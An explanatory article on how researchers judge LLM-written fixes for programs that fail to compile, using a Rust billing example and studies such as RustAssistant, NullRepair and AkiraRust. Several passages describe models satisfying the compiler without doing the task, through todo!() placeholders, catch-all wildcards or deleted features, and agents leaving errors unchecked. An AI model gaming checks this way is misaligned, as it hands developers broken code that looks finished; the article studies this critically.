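# Judging AI-written fixes for programs that do not compile: compilers, tests and what the developer meant

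## Broken programs, fixes and the missing specification

A compiler translates source code, the text that programmers write in a language such as C, Rust or TypeScript, into a form that a computer can run. If the code breaks a rule of the language, the compiler rejects it and prints an error message, and the program can't be run until someone changes the code. More and more often, the change comes from a large language model, a system that learns patterns from huge amounts of text and code and can write both. The model receives the broken code and the error message and proposes an edit. Anyone can check whether the edited program compiles by running the compiler, but it is much harder to tell whether the program does what its author wanted, and the methods researchers use to judge this sometimes give different answers.

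### What a compiler checks

Some of the rules concern syntax, the grammar of the language. A missing bracket, for example, is a syntax error. Others concern names, such as the rule against using an undeclared variable or function. Many of the rest concern types. A type is a kind of value, such as a whole number or a piece of text. Before the program runs, the compiler's type checker tests whether each operation fits the values it is given. Multiplying a price by a customer's name fails that test. A program that passes is well-typed. Rust adds ownership rules, which restrict what parts of a program may hold or change a piece of data at any moment. These rules prevent a large class of memory faults. A compilation error is a fault of any of these kinds that makes the compiler reject the program.

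In large projects, few compilation errors are syntax errors such as the missing semicolons that beginners mostly associate with them. *ComBench* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) collected 200 compilation errors from four big open-source C and C++ projects, and only 23 were syntax errors. The largest group, 85, involved names that the code had not declared, had declared twice or had declared in conflicting ways, and another 41 were type errors. The paper also cites a large study in which 37.4% of C++ developers' builds and 29.7% of Java developers' builds failed to compile, with median repair times of five and twelve minutes respectively.

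A program with a logic error compiles and runs but does the wrong thing, and its developers learn of the error from a failed test or an annoyed user. By contrast, a compiler always catches a compilation error immediately and reports a line number and a description. These greatly help whoever has to repair the code, but Li and colleagues point out that the reported line may show only a symptom of a fault elsewhere, and that a single message can fit several different repairs.

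A type checker is also a limited way to judge programs. It accepts only programs it can show to be free of certain faults, so it rejects some that would have run without trouble. It also accepts many programs that are useless to their authors. If a function must return a whole number, the type checker ensures that it does, but doesn't check whether it is the right number.

### How a language model proposes a fix

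The basic procedure is a loop. Software sends the model the code and the compiler's message, and the model returns an edit. The software applies the edit and compiles the code again. If errors remain, it sends the model the new code and the new message.

Kjellberg, Staron and Fotrousi (2026) tested about the simplest possible repair loop in *From LLMs to Agents in Programming*. They gave 16 language models 699 programming tasks to solve in C. When a program failed to compile, the next prompt contained the program, the error message and a request to fix the code. This continued until the program compiled or the model had used five rounds. The loop raised the share of programs that compiled by 5.3 to 79.4 percentage points, depending on the model. Tools for repairing existing projects, such as the Rust tool described in *Fixing Rust Compilation Errors using LLMs* (Deligiannis and Mehrotra,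 2023), run the same loop on the code around the error.

Kjellberg and colleagues' loop stopped as soon as the compiler accepted the program, and no step in it checked whether the program performed the task. The loop would therefore also stop if a model satisfied the compiler by leaving out the difficult part.

Most programmers now meet this loop inside a coding agent, which is a language model that can use tools to read files, edit them and run commands over many turns. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes three phases that blend together in one such agent's work. The model gathers context, acts and verifies the results, for instance by running tests. The model decides when to compile, and sometimes it does not compile its changes. *Trellis* (Du, Ou and colleagues, 2026) followed three models with freely downloadable weights as they worked on C, C++ and TypeScript projects. Among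 the attempts that produced a final patch (a set of edits to a project's code), 24% to 37% introduced at least one compilation error along the way, depending on the model. Of those, 30% to 74% still had compilation errors at the end. In 17% to 38% of these failures, the agent had introduced an error and then never compiled the affected file again.

When the agents did repair their errors, over half of the repairs that Du and colleagues observed changed between one and five lines. A reviewer can read an edit of that size in a few seconds, but the changed lines do not contain the information the reviewer needs to judge it, even when the program is very small.

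### The function "balance" and five ways to fix it

Suppose, as an invented example, that a shop keeps its orders in a program written in Rust. Each order has a status, and a function called `balance` works out what the customer still owes. At first there are two statuses, Unpaid and Paid. Then a developer adds a third, Refunded, and does not touch the function:

```rust
enum Status {
    Unpaid,
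    Paid,
    Refunded, // new
}

fn balance(status: Status, price: u32) -> u32 {
    match status {
        Status::Unpaid => price,
        Status::Paid => 0,
    }
}
```

The `enum` at the top lists the statuses an order can have. The `match` below it compares the order's status with the pattern on each line in turn and runs the code to the right of the arrow for the first pattern that fits. In Rust, each of these lines is an arm. As Rust's *The match Control Flow Construct* explains, the arms must together cover every possible value. They did until the developer added the Refunded status. No arm covers it, so the compiler rejects the whole program with an error that names the missing pattern.

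The developer meant a refunded customer to owe nothing. Here are five fixes, any of which a model might propose:

- Fix A adds the arm `Status::Refunded => 0`. This is what the developer in fact wrote.
- Fix B adds the arm `_ => price`. The underscore is a wildcard that fits any value the earlier arms did not, so every other status returns the price.
- Fix C adds the arm `Status::Refunded => todo!()`, which stops the program with a "not yet implemented" error whenever it reaches a refunded order.
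- Fix D deletes `Refunded` from the list of statuses. No other part of the program uses it yet, so nothing else breaks.
- Fix E merges two cases into one arm, `Status::Paid | Status::Refunded => 0`.

All five compile. Only A and E do what the developer meant, and those two behave identically although their text differs.

The other three fixes go wrong in different ways. With fix B, the shop bills a customer the full price of an order it has already refunded, and no error message appears. The wildcard also covers any status added later, so the compiler will not report the next omission in this function either. Fix C bills nobody wrongly, but the program stops at its first refunded order. Fix D restores the last version that worked and handles Unpaid and Paid orders as the program always has, but it removes the one thing the developer was trying to add.

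The compiler's own advice points towards both fixes B and C, though they may look contrived. Debian's *E0004.stderr*, a stored copy of the Rust compiler's message for this kind of error, includes a help text that recommends either a wildcard or an explicit pattern, and the explicit arm it prints has `todo!()` on the right-hand side. Rust's *Macro todo* presents `todo!` as a placeholder that lets unfinished code through type analysis while the programmer works on something else. The advice is reasonable for a programmer, who presumably intends to replace the placeholder later, but an automatic loop that stops when the program compiles will leave it in. Rust's longer explanation of the error suggests naming every case when there are only a few, which rules out the wildcard here. It doesn't specify what a refunded customer owes, and no compiler could supply that.

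### Specifications, tests and developer fixes

A specification is a statement, separate from the code, of what the program must do. In the example, one sentence would be enough: "A customer owes the price until the order is paid, and owes nothing after payment or a refund." Anyone who has that sentence can see that A and E are right and the others are wrong. But nobody wrote it down, so there was only the developer's intent, meaning what the developer wanted the program to do, whether or not it was recorded.

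Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, calls the difference between what a user means and what a program does the "intent gap", and shows that even a simple request can create one. A request to "remove duplicates" from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, or dropping every number that occurs more than once, which gives 1, 3, 4. Both readings lead to sensible programs that compile.

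Writing the specification down helps only if the specification is right. Lahiri says it must accept correct programs and reject incorrect ones, and the second requirement is easy to get wrong. In one of Lahiri's examples, a model had to specify a function that finds the elements two lists have in common. Its specification required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers rated it strong, but a function that always returns an empty list satisfies it. In this research, an oracle is whatever decides whether an output or a fix is right. Lahiri argues that the user is the only oracle for the specification itself.

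The most common kind of specification is a test, which runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. A test of `balance` might supply a Paid order with a price of 50 and expect 0. Tests take little effort to write, and anyone can rerun them after each change, but each one covers a single case. The newsletter Computer Things gives the example of a test for a function that should return the largest number in a list. A function that returns the largest distance from zero also passes, because the two give the same result unless the number farthest from zero is negative. All five fixes to `balance` pass the test with the Paid order, since none changes what happens to Paid orders.

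Most research on program repair deals with programs that run but misbehave, and tests have a settled role in repairing them. According to the survey *Program Repair* (Gao, Noller and Roychoudhury, 2022), a repair tool starts from a faulty program and a criterion of correctness, usually a collection of tests. The tests that fail show the fault, and those that pass show the behaviour that the repair has to keep.

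A compilation error removes this starting point. No test can run on a program that does not build, so there are no passing and failing tests to compare, and no observed behaviour to keep. The language's definition may not help either. It determines a program's semantics, meaning how the program behaves, but in Deligiannis and Mehrotra's view code that is not even well-typed has no well-defined semantics, though that is open to dispute. Tests from before the error may well exist, and they become useful again once a fix makes the program build. But the shop's tests would date from when orders were either Unpaid or Paid, so they would not cover refunds, which are the only thing in question.

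Researchers often do have the developer fix, the change that the project's own developers made to remove the same error. Open-source projects keep a public history of their code, so researchers can find a version that failed to compile and the later change that repaired it. Li and colleagues built their collection by tracing each failure to a later change and cutting that change down to the files connected with the error. They kept the pair only if they could reproduce the failure and then make the build succeed by applying the developer's edit. A developer fix is good evidence of intent, because it usually comes from someone who knew the project and had to keep working with the result. It is still only one of the acceptable answers, as fix E shows, and it does not yet exist when a programmer's code has just broken.

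Without a specification, evaluators fall back on substitutes:

- Compile success is the share of fixes after which the program builds without errors.
- Evaluators who run tests call a fix plausible if it passes the tests they use to accept it, and overfitting if it passes them but is wrong on behaviour that they do not check.
- Exact match is agreement between the text of a fix and the text of the developer fix, under a stated rule for ignoring spacing and the like.
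- To compare behaviour instead of text, evaluators can use differential testing, in which they run the fixed program and the developer's version on the same inputs and look for different results.
- In review, a developer or a language model reads the fix and decides whether to accept it.

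## Whether a program that fails to compile has a meaning to preserve

Evaluators need these substitutes only if a broken program cannot itself show what a fix should keep. The argument that it cannot, which Deligiannis and Mehrotra rely on, runs like this in full:

1. A fix should keep what the program's author meant.
2. If a program runs, what it already does is evidence of what its author meant.
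3. A language with compile-time checks defines behaviour only for programs that pass them.
4. A program that fails the checks therefore has no behaviour to compare a fix with, and an evaluator needs other evidence.

Few people would dispute that a fix should respect the author's intent. The claim that a fix should preserve what a running program does holds only loosely, since a program that needs repair does at least one thing its author did not mean. But most of the program usually works, and a repair should not break that part.

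Logozzo and Ball (2012), in *Modular and Verified Automatic Program Repair*, turned this idea into a definition for programs that already compile. A trace is the record of one run. The property being checked, such as never reading past the end of an array, determines whether each possible trace is good or bad. A verified repair is a change to the source code that removes bad traces and increases the number of good ones. They generated such repairs from the warnings of a static analyser, a tool that looks for faults without running the code, and found verified repairs for over 80% of the warnings on the .NET framework libraries.

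The definition is exact and doesn't require anyone to write down what the program is for. But it covers only one property at a time, and it doesn't specify what the program should now compute on a run that used to overrun an array.

The compiler rejects the function `balance` because it has no arm to handle the Refunded status. If a rejected program has no traces, a fix can neither remove bad traces nor lose good ones. Under the definition, fix B, which bills refunded customers the full price, then does as well as fix A. So it matters a great deal whether only accepted programs have behaviour.

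### Behaviour without types

*Type Safety via Hoare Logic with Separation and Pure Types* (2026) states the strict view with the example of a function that returns the first element of a list. If a program calls the function on a number, the type checker can detect the error in advance, and the program "must not be allowed to run". If a program calls it on an empty list, the types are correct but the call fails at run time.

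That rule determines which programs may run, but language theorists often still work out what a forbidden program would do. They need to describe what it means for a program to go wrong in order to prove the classic theorem about type systems, that well-typed programs don't go wrong.

*Ill-Typed Programs Don't Evaluate* (Ramsay and Walpole, 2023) gives evaluation rules for a small functional language that apply to expressions whatever their type. An expression is stuck if it has no next step under these rules and is not yet a finished value, and a program goes wrong if it reaches a stuck expression. Under rules of this kind, `if true then 1 else (1, 1)` evaluates to 1, although many type systems reject it because one branch is a number and the other a pair.

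Ramsay and Walpole distinguish expressions that a checker merely fails to type from those that their system can prove will never produce a value, such as subtracting one from a pair. A programmer sees a type error in both cases, but in the first the program has a good result.

### Putting the error off until run time

GHC, the main Haskell compiler, has an option that turns many type errors into warnings and lets compilation finish. The GHC manual page *Deferring type errors to runtime* gives the example of a program that declares `a` to be a whole number, sets it to a character, and then prints the letter b without using `a`. With the option on, the program compiles and prints b. If the program did use `a`, it would run up to that point and stop with a type error.

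*Equality proofs and deferred type errors* (Vytiniotis, Peyton Jones and Magalhães, 2012) describes the technique behind the option. As GHC translates a program, it keeps proofs that one type equals another. No proof exists that the character type equals the whole-number type, so the technique lets a computation that never returns a result take the place of that proof. Code that depends on the missing proof fails when the program reaches it.

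GHC does not infer what the programmer wanted. In another of the manual's examples, a program passes the number 0 through a variable declared as a character and back into one declared as a number. The value would start and end as a number, but the program still stops because GHC never performs the invalid conversion.

Suppose Rust had such an option for missing arms. The deferred version of `balance` would return the price for Unpaid orders, return 0 for Paid orders, and stop with an error at the first Refunded one, as fix C does. The program would then have good and bad runs, so Logozzo and Ball's definition would apply, with "never stops with an error" as the property. Fixes A, B and E meet the definition because they keep the good runs and turn the bad one into a good one. Fix C fails because it keeps the bad run. Fix D removes the bad run by making refunded orders impossible, but it adds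 no good run, so on a literal reading it fails too.

That is better than having no behaviour at all, because it rules out two of the three wrong fixes. It cannot rule out fix B, because no run of the deferred program shows what a refunded customer owes.

With this option, GHC can defer errors from mismatched types and undeclared variables, but not from malformed type signatures or linear types, which control how many times a program uses a value and are related to Rust's ownership rules. A syntax error stops GHC before it has any types to check.

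Hazel, a research language with its own editor, inserts a hole wherever code is missing or malformed and wraps a hole around each type error, so every state of the editor is a program that Hazel can run (Blinn, Li and colleagues, 2024, *Statically Contextualizing Large Language Models with Typed Holes*). Blinn and colleagues used this to run unit tests on code from language models even when part of the code was ill-typed. They consider testing better than the common practice of counting the edits between the model's code and a single correct answer.

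With most compilers, no test can run on a program that does not build. Hazel is an exception, but even in Hazel, a test cannot pass or fail informatively if its result depends on what belongs in the hole.

### What rejected programs do when they run

Seidel, Jhala and Weimer (2016), in *Dynamic Witnesses for Static Type Errors (or, Ill-Typed Programs Usually Go Wrong)*, measured how often a rejected program misbehaves if someone runs it anyway. They recorded 46 students at work in OCaml, a functional language with strict type checking, and collected 4,509 programs that the compiler had refused. One of their examples is a factorial function:

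```ocaml
let rec fac n =
  if n <= 0 then
    true
  else
    n * fac (n - 1)
```

The student should have written 1 where the code has `true`. A run of `fac 1` gets stuck at the multiplication of 1 by `true`.

The researchers' tool finds such runs automatically by calling a function on placeholders instead of real inputs. It assigns a type to a placeholder only when the program does something that requires one, such as a number or a pair. Otherwise the tool might run `fac` on a piece of text, and the resulting crash would not help explain the student's mistake. If the tool finds a failing run this way, no choice of input types could have made the function safe.

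The tool found a failing run for about 85% of the programs. A few of these had undeclared names or endless loops, and the rest, at least 77% of all the programs, had true type errors. Seidel and colleagues examined by hand a sample of the programs for which the tool found no failing run, and concluded that most had none, at least under the tool's rules. In one, a student looked up a key in a list of text entries and gave an empty list as the default answer. The types clash, but the key was in the list, so the program would never have used the default. These were small programs by beginners, and the proportions may well differ in professional code.

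Runs that don't fail make fixes harder to judge. `fac 0` finishes and returns `true`, but the right fix has to change that result. Another student wrote a function that should return a list of *n* copies of a value. OCaml rejects it, but if it is run anyway, it never gets stuck and returns an empty list for every input, so a fix that kept this behaviour would be useless.

The point at which a run gets stuck may also be some distance from the mistake. `fac` gets stuck at the multiplication, which is correct, because of a value from another line. Seidel and colleagues used failing runs to guess which expression was at fault, and were right about 70% of the time, judged by what the student changed in the next version that passed the type checker. Even when a reader knows which expression to replace, the run does not show what to put there. Any whole number in place of `true` will compile, including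 0, which would make the factorial of every number 0.

*Debugging Functional Programs by Interpretation* (2024) describes another tool that runs ill-typed OCaml. In one of the paper's examples, the tool reduces `1 < 2 < 3` to `true < 3` and then reports a type error. Most people who write that expression mean that 1 is less than 2 and 2 is less than 3, which is what it means in Python. The tool's steps follow OCaml's rules, but they lead away from what the programmer probably meant.

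### Rust without its ownership rules

Ownership errors suit this treatment better than most, because the rules mainly forbid things. They have little effect on what an accepted program computes. Take these two lines, where `orders` is a list of text entries:

```rust
let backup = orders;
println!("{}", orders[0]);
```

The first line moves the list to a new owner, `backup`, and the compiler then rejects any further use of `orders`. *A Grounded Conceptual Model for Ownership Types in Rust* (2023), in a proposed replacement for a chapter of the standard Rust textbook, describes a move at run time as just a copy. The move copies the small record of where the list is stored, so both names lead to the same entries. If the compiler let the program through, the second line would print the first order. A fix that makes a full copy of the list, or lends the list to `backup`, prints the same thing.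 An evaluator can therefore compare the fix with the broken program.

Experienced Rust programmers routinely reason like this. *The Usability of Ownership* (2020) discusses sound programs that the compiler can't prove sound, for instance because it treats a loan of one field as a loan of the whole structure across a function call. The programmer then has to find a small change that preserves the semantics and that the compiler will accept.

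*Rust-lancet* (2024) automates that job with a fixed set of templates. According to *Refactoring and Equivalence in Rust* (2026), the tool checks that each proposed fix leaves the program's observable output unchanged, using a special semantics that covers programs that do not yet compile. It repaired a large majority of 160 programs with ownership errors and produced no incorrect fix. The tool's project page reports that the compiler's own hints repaired only 45 of the same programs.

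This is the best evidence against the claim that rejected programs have no behaviour worth comparing, but it comes from the most favourable kind of error. The two lines above formed a complete program that broke a rule about memory. In `balance`, the author left something out, so there is no output for a refunded order to compare.

The method does not work for every ownership error. Suppose the first line had instead passed the list to a function that frees its memory before returning. Without the ownership rules, the second line would then read memory that no longer holds the list, and its output would be arbitrary. The compiler was right to reject that program, which has no meaningful output for a fix to preserve.

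### When the program runs and is still wrong

In Python the old behaviour is nearly always available, but it may not be what the developer meant. For example, the expression `3 * "4"` multiplies a whole number by a piece of text. The equivalent does not compile in Rust, but Python defines this operation as repetition, so it runs the expression and returns the text "444".

Suppose a shop's web form delivers prices as text, and a customer orders three items at 4 each. The shop wants 12, but the program repeats the text three times and produces "444". That behaviour is fully defined, and a fix that preserved it would preserve the bug. An evaluator who compared outputs before and after would mark down the correct fix, which converts the text to a number first. Another programmer might have written the same expression to print a row of fours, and for that programmer "444" is right.

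If the shop's programmer has labelled the total as a whole number, an optional type checker for Python will report the line, but Python will still run it. A line can therefore fail a static check yet have a defined behaviour. In this case, we can't infer what the author meant from what the program does.

Java has a similar arrangement on a larger scale. A Java variable may hold `null`, meaning there is no object, and a program that tries to use the missing object stops with an error. NullAway, a checker developed at Uber, treats "may be null" as part of a variable's type and reports code that could fail this way. Because projects compile and run without NullAway, its reports are not compilation errors, and researchers can compare how each program behaves before and after the fix.

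Karimipour, Joos and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Based Repair of Static Nullability Errors*, gave three systems 1,119 of NullAway's error reports from 12 projects. One system gave a language model the code and the report in a single prompt, and another was a general coding agent. The third, their own NullRepair, leads a model through a decision chart and shows it how the rest of the project handles the same value. They then ran the projects' unit tests, which NullRepair had not been given.

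| System | Reports resolved | Unit tests that failed afterwards (of 15,003) |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | 78% | 1,233 |
| Single prompt | 72% | 2,822 |
| NullRepair | 63% | 35 |

NullRepair ranked last when fixes were judged by the checker, but first by a wide margin when they were judged by the tests. The margin probably exaggerates the difference in the number of bad fixes, since one bad fix can break hundreds of tests and over half of the agent's failures came from a single project. But it is hard to attribute the ranking itself to these effects.

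For example, one function looked up a communication channel and returned `null` if there was none. The two simpler systems both changed it to stop with an error instead, and the code then passed the checker. But elsewhere in the project, the code that creates channels first called this function to check that the channel did not already exist. After the fix, every attempt to create a new channel failed.

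Existing behaviour was therefore very useful evidence, but it was not enough to judge every fix. Three of the paper's authors also reviewed fixes for 75 reports without knowing which system had written them. They judged 30 of NullRepair's 75 fixes likely unacceptable, compared with 39 of the agent's and 45 of the single prompt's. Their first ratings agreed only slightly better than chance, and they settled the differences by discussion. So although NullRepair's fixes broke almost no tests, a developer would probably refuse many of them.

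The reviewers judged 42 of the 75 reports to be false alarms, because the value could never be null at that point. In those cases, the right fix leaves the program's behaviour unchanged. The other 33 were genuine, so the fix has to replace a crash with some other behaviour, and the old runs do not show what that should be. In one example, the program needed the centre of a map that might not exist, and NullRepair used the point (-1, -1) because another class in the project already did so. That is also evidence of intent, but it comes from reading the project, and running the faulty code would not have revealed it.

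### Programs that compile and have no defined behaviour

The argument also wrongly assumes that every program which passes the checks has a meaning. A program has undefined behaviour if it does something for which the language's definition sets no requirement, such as reading memory it has already freed. Rust's checks normally prevent this, but programmers can bypass some of them with the keyword `unsafe`. Code that does so can compile, run and print a plausible answer that the language does not guarantee.

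*AkiraRust* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses cooperating language-model agents to repair Rust programs that compile but have undefined behaviour. The cases come from the test collection of Miri, a tool that detects such behaviour, and cover 47 common types. In one type, the program requests a block of memory with one alignment (a rule about which addresses the block may start at) and releases it with another. The two alignments must match, but which one to change depends on what the developer intended. An evaluator therefore faces much the same difficulty as with a program that fails to compile.

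Jiang and colleagues report two scores for AkiraRust. Its *pass* rate, the share of repaired programs in which Miri finds nothing wrong, is 100%. Its *exec* rate, the share that also pass a check of semantic correctness, is about 92%. Language models working alone typically had exec rates of 25% to 50%. The paper also reports both rates for RustBrain, an earlier repair tool by some of the same researchers.

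A language-model agent performs the semantic check. It reads the repaired code, infers what the developer probably wanted, and writes unit tests for that. It then produces several variants of the repair and accepts the repair if at least one variant passes all the tests. The score therefore measures agreement with a model's guess at the developer's intent. AkiraRust also uses this agent during the repair to decide whether to continue, so the same agent both guides the repairs and scores them.

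Jiang and colleagues report that the agent was 85% accurate, but 88% of their test cases were faulty, so calling every program faulty would have been slightly more accurate. The agent also wrongly flagged 5 of every 12 sound programs. At that rate, it would have accepted only about 58% of AkiraRust's repairs even if all of them were correct, yet it accepted 92%. Its error rates on the final repairs were evidently different from those in the test, and the 92% is hard to interpret without knowing those rates.

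### How much of the meaning is missing

A rejected program can have behaviour in some languages, but an evaluator often has little or none to work with. The standard compilers for C++ and Rust produce nothing to run when a program fails their checks, so someone has to build a version that defers the errors to run time or fall back on the last version that compiled.

How much such a version recovers depends on the kind of error and its location. An undeclared name, for example, belongs to the largest group in Li and colleagues' collection. If a program calls a function that doesn't exist, deferring the error allows every run that avoids the call. That leaves nearly the whole program usable if the call is in a rarely used report, but almost nothing if it is in the startup code.

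Compile errors and missing meaning do not always occur in the same place. In `balance`, the meaning is missing almost exactly where the error lies and is intact everywhere else. In the two lines about `backup`, the compiler reports an error although no meaning is missing. `fac 0` runs to the end and gives a wrong result, and nothing marks that result as suspect.

Recovered behaviour is therefore more useful for exposing bad fixes than for confirming good ones. If a sixth fix to `balance` made paid orders owe the full price again, a comparison with the deferred version would catch it. An evaluator would have good grounds to reject that fix but couldn't be certain it was wrong, because the old result might have been another case like `fac 0`. There would still be nothing to compare for the refunded order.

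## RustAssistant: three datasets and two ways of judging a fix

If the broken program cannot show that a fix is right, an evaluator needs other evidence. Deligiannis, Mehrotra and colleagues used two kinds when they evaluated RustAssistant, a Microsoft Research tool that repairs Rust compilation errors with a language model. They wrote tests for the small programs, and for real projects they read the fixes and compared them with the developers' code. Their published counts show how much the success rate depends on the standard used to judge a fix.

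The success rates are out of date, because the 2023 preprint used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which current models far surpass. The version presented at a software engineering conference, *RustAssistant* (Deligiannis, Lal and colleagues, 2025), reports the same rate of roughly 74% on real projects. A second-hand web summary, Aktagon's *RustAssistant* (2026), gives 252 of 270 and 37 of 50 for the two datasets with tests, compared with 250 and 36 in the preprint, so the revision seems to have changed little. Researchers still use the tool as a baseline. For example, Jiang and colleagues compared AkiraRust with it on programs with undefined behaviour, although RustAssistant's designers had excluded errors involving `unsafe` code.

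Deligiannis, Mehrotra and colleagues require a fix to pass the compiler, which they call an objective criterion, and to retain the intended semantics, which they call subjective. They argue that the second requirement needs "external judgement" because the broken code has no well-defined semantics.

RustAssistant itself uses only the first requirement, that the code compiles. When the researchers compare the tool with other repair research, they describe passing the compiler as its correctness specification. They also see an advantage in needing no tests, because anyone who is ready to build their code can use the tool. They consider the intended semantics only when they grade the results.

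### How the tool chooses between candidate fixes

RustAssistant compiles the project and picks one error. It sends the model the error message and 50 lines of code on either side of each location in the message. It instructs the model to fix the error without using `unsafe` code or adding anything unnecessary. The model replies with a list of changed lines in a fixed format. When an earlier version of the prompt required the whole revised passage, GPT-3.5 tended to change code unrelated to the error, and fewer than 10% of the real projects compiled afterwards.

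The tool applies the edit and compiles the code again. If the edit causes new errors, the tool groups them with the original one and keeps working until the group is empty. If the group stops changing or has included too many different errors, the tool gives up and restores the code to how it was before the attempt.

Grouping matters because a correct repair may take several steps. In an example from Stack Overflow, a function looks up an entry in a shared table and returns a reference to it. A lock protects the table, but the function releases the lock when it ends, so the compiler rejects the reference. GPT-4 first changed the function to return a shared pointer, which stays valid after the lock is released. That caused a new error because the code still declared the table as holding plain values. GPT-4 then changed the declaration, and the program compiled. The accepted answer uses the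 same kind of pointer.

RustAssistant can also ask the model for several candidate edits at each step. It tries each one and keeps the edit that leaves the fewest compiler errors. In the example, the correct first edit leaves one error. A candidate that replaced the function's body with `todo!()` would leave none, so RustAssistant would keep that instead. All five fixes to `balance` leave no errors, so the error count can't distinguish them. *CCrepairBench* (2025), which deals with C++, later trained a model with a reward for semantic integrity as well as for compiling, to discourage trivial fixes.

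In a talk about the 2025 paper, Deligiannis said that the loop handles complex fixes "while ensuring correctness and alignment with the developer's intent". That claim is too strong, because the loop ends when the code compiles. In the talk's own example, a program checks whether one logging level is greater than or equal to another, and the compiler rejects the comparison because the type lacks a trait, a set of functions that a type must provide. The model adds the missing traits. If it does so in the usual way, by having Rust generate the comparison, Rust ranks the levels in the order the code lists them. If the developer had listed them from highest to lowest, the program would compile but log the wrong messages.

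### Small programs with tests

For the first dataset, the researchers wrote 270 small programs, each triggering a different one of the Rust compiler's 506 official error codes. They left out codes that no longer applied and those about packages, build settings, links to other languages and `unsafe` code. They wrote a test for each program to specify its intended behaviour, and defined passing it as fixing the error "in a semantics-preserving way".

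The second dataset contains 50 programs from Stack Overflow questions about memory safety and safe use of threads. Code in such questions is often incomplete, so the researchers filled in what was missing and again wrote the tests themselves. These are the results for GPT-4 on both datasets:

| Dataset | Candidates per step | Compiled | Compiled and passed the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small programs (270) | 1 | 262 | 249 |
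| Small programs (270) | 5 | 264 | 250 |
| Stack Overflow (50) | 1 | 42 | 37 |
| Stack Overflow (50) | 5 | 43 | 36 |

With five candidates, 14 of the small programs and 7 of the Stack Overflow programs compiled but failed their tests. Judging fixes by compilation alone would therefore have overstated the success rate by about 5 percentage points for the small programs and 14 for the Stack Overflow programs. Seven programs are too few for a precise rate, but the gap is plausibly wider for harder problems. GPT-4 needed up to 15 rounds to fix a Stack Overflow program and at most 6 to fix a small one.

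Extra candidates barely helped GPT-4. On the Stack Overflow programs, one more compiled and one fewer passed, which could easily be chance. They helped GPT-3.5 much more. The number of small programs that compiled rose from 155 to 216, and the number that passed rose from 143 to 199. Choosing by error count seems useful when a model's fixes often fail to compile, but it is little help in telling candidates apart once nearly all of them compile.

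Compile success also worked well for comparing versions of the tool. The researchers tried four versions of the answer format with GPT-3.5 on the small programs, adding one feature at a time. The number of programs that compiled rose from 32 to 69, 168 and 216, and the number that passed the tests rose from 29 to 65, 157 and 199. With differences this large and programs this short, compile success was enough to choose the best format without running the tests.

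In one of the small programs that GPT-4 got wrong, a function called `get_value` stores 7.0 in a variable, changes it with the line `val <<= 2.0` and returns the result. The operator `<<=` shifts the binary digits of a whole number to the left, which doubles the number for each place. Rust doesn't define the operator for floating-point numbers, which can have a fractional part, so the compiler rejects the line. GPT-4 replaced the shift with a multiplication but kept the 2.0. The function then returned 14 instead of 28, the result of shifting 7 by two places, and the test failed.

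The researchers point out that another fix would have been to make the value a whole number and keep the shift. The function would then return 28, but as a different type, so a test that compared the result with 28.0 would not compile. Whether this fix counts as right could depend on how someone happened to write the test.

The intent here is also hard to determine, because the researchers wrote `get_value` only to trigger an error. The right answer is 28 because they decided that the shift was the part to preserve. A real programmer who made this mistake might have thought that `<<= 2.0` doubles a number, and wanted 14. In this dataset, a test checks for the behaviour its author chose as the intended one, which is a clear standard but weaker evidence of what developers mean.

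*SafeTrans* (2025) found a similar gap when language models translated C programs into Rust and then repaired the compilation errors. For every model, a larger share of the programs compiled after repair than passed the tests. An important difference is that the original C program can be run to show what the Rust version should do.

### Real projects, judged by compiling and then by hand

The third dataset comes from the 100 most widely used Rust libraries. The researchers built commits, which are saved versions of a project, from the libraries' histories to see which failed. They found 182 suitable commits with 925 compilation errors. Nobody wrote tests for these. The first measure was whether the commit compiled after RustAssistant finished.

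With GPT-4 and five candidates per step, RustAssistant fixed every error in 134 commits, or 73.6%, which is the "roughly 74%" in the abstract. It fixed 846 of the 925 individual errors, or 91.5%. One remaining error is enough to stop a project from building, so the lower figure is closer to what a developer would experience.

The choice of unit can also change how useful a feature appears. In tests using GPT-3.5 and five candidates, when the researchers turned off error grouping, the number of commits that compiled fell only from 65 to 59, but the number of errors fixed fell from 509 to 129.

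They then read the fixes in all 134 commits that compiled and sorted the commits into four categories:

- In 55 commits, the fixes were *unambiguous*. The errors were ones that mostly have a single solution, such as a missing semicolon.
- In 41, the fixes *matched* the developer's code in the library.
- In 29, a fix did not match, but the researchers estimated that the program would behave the same when run.
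- In 9, they estimated that a fix changed how the program behaves.

The worst fix in a commit decides its category. A commit with ten matching fixes and one that changes behaviour counts among the 9. The success rate then depends on which categories an evaluator accepts:

| Standard | Commits that meet it | Share of all 182 |
|---|---|---|
| The commit compiles | 134 | 73.6% |
| It compiles, and no fix changes runtime behaviour in the researchers' estimate | 125 | 68.7% |
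| Every fix is unambiguous or matches the developer's code | 96 | 52.7% |

The preprint's introduction lists 92.59%, 72% and 73.63% together as the shares that RustAssistant fixed in the three datasets. The first two count programs that passed a test of their behaviour, while the third requires only that the code compiles. The 68.7% figure is fairer to compare with the first two, though it comes from reading the code instead of running it.

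### What separated the fixes

Some of the matching fixes show that the models can apply common Rust idioms. In one, a library called a deprecated function, which Rust's maintainers advise replacing with `compare_exchange`. The old function returned the previous value, while `compare_exchange` reports success and failure separately. RustAssistant switched to the new function and added a short piece of code that extracts the previous value in either case, as the developers had done.

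The old behaviour is available here because a deprecated function still works. Calling one normally stops a build only if the project treats warnings as errors. The commit may well have compiled when its developer wrote it and failed only under the researchers' newer compiler. An evaluator could build it with an older compiler and compare its behaviour with that of the fixed version.

The 29 commits in the third category are harder to score. One of them contained this function from a library for text of limited length:

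```rust
pub const fn remaining_capacity(&self) -> usize
```

Marking a function `const` lets other code call it during compilation, for instance to set the size of an array. A `const` function may call only other `const` functions, but `remaining_capacity` was marked `const` and called `capacity`, which was not. The developer added `const` to `capacity`, while RustAssistant removed it from `remaining_capacity`.

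Both versions return the same number when the program runs, so an ordinary test would pass either way. But other code can no longer call RustAssistant's version during compilation, which the developer wanted to allow. The library function is public, so any outside program that calls it that way would stop building, even though the library itself compiles. Deligiannis, Mehrotra and colleagues call such fixes reasonable but not what the programmer intended. They found similar cases with the keywords that control whether data can change and whether outside code can use a function. They suggest telling the model to try the stricter option first.

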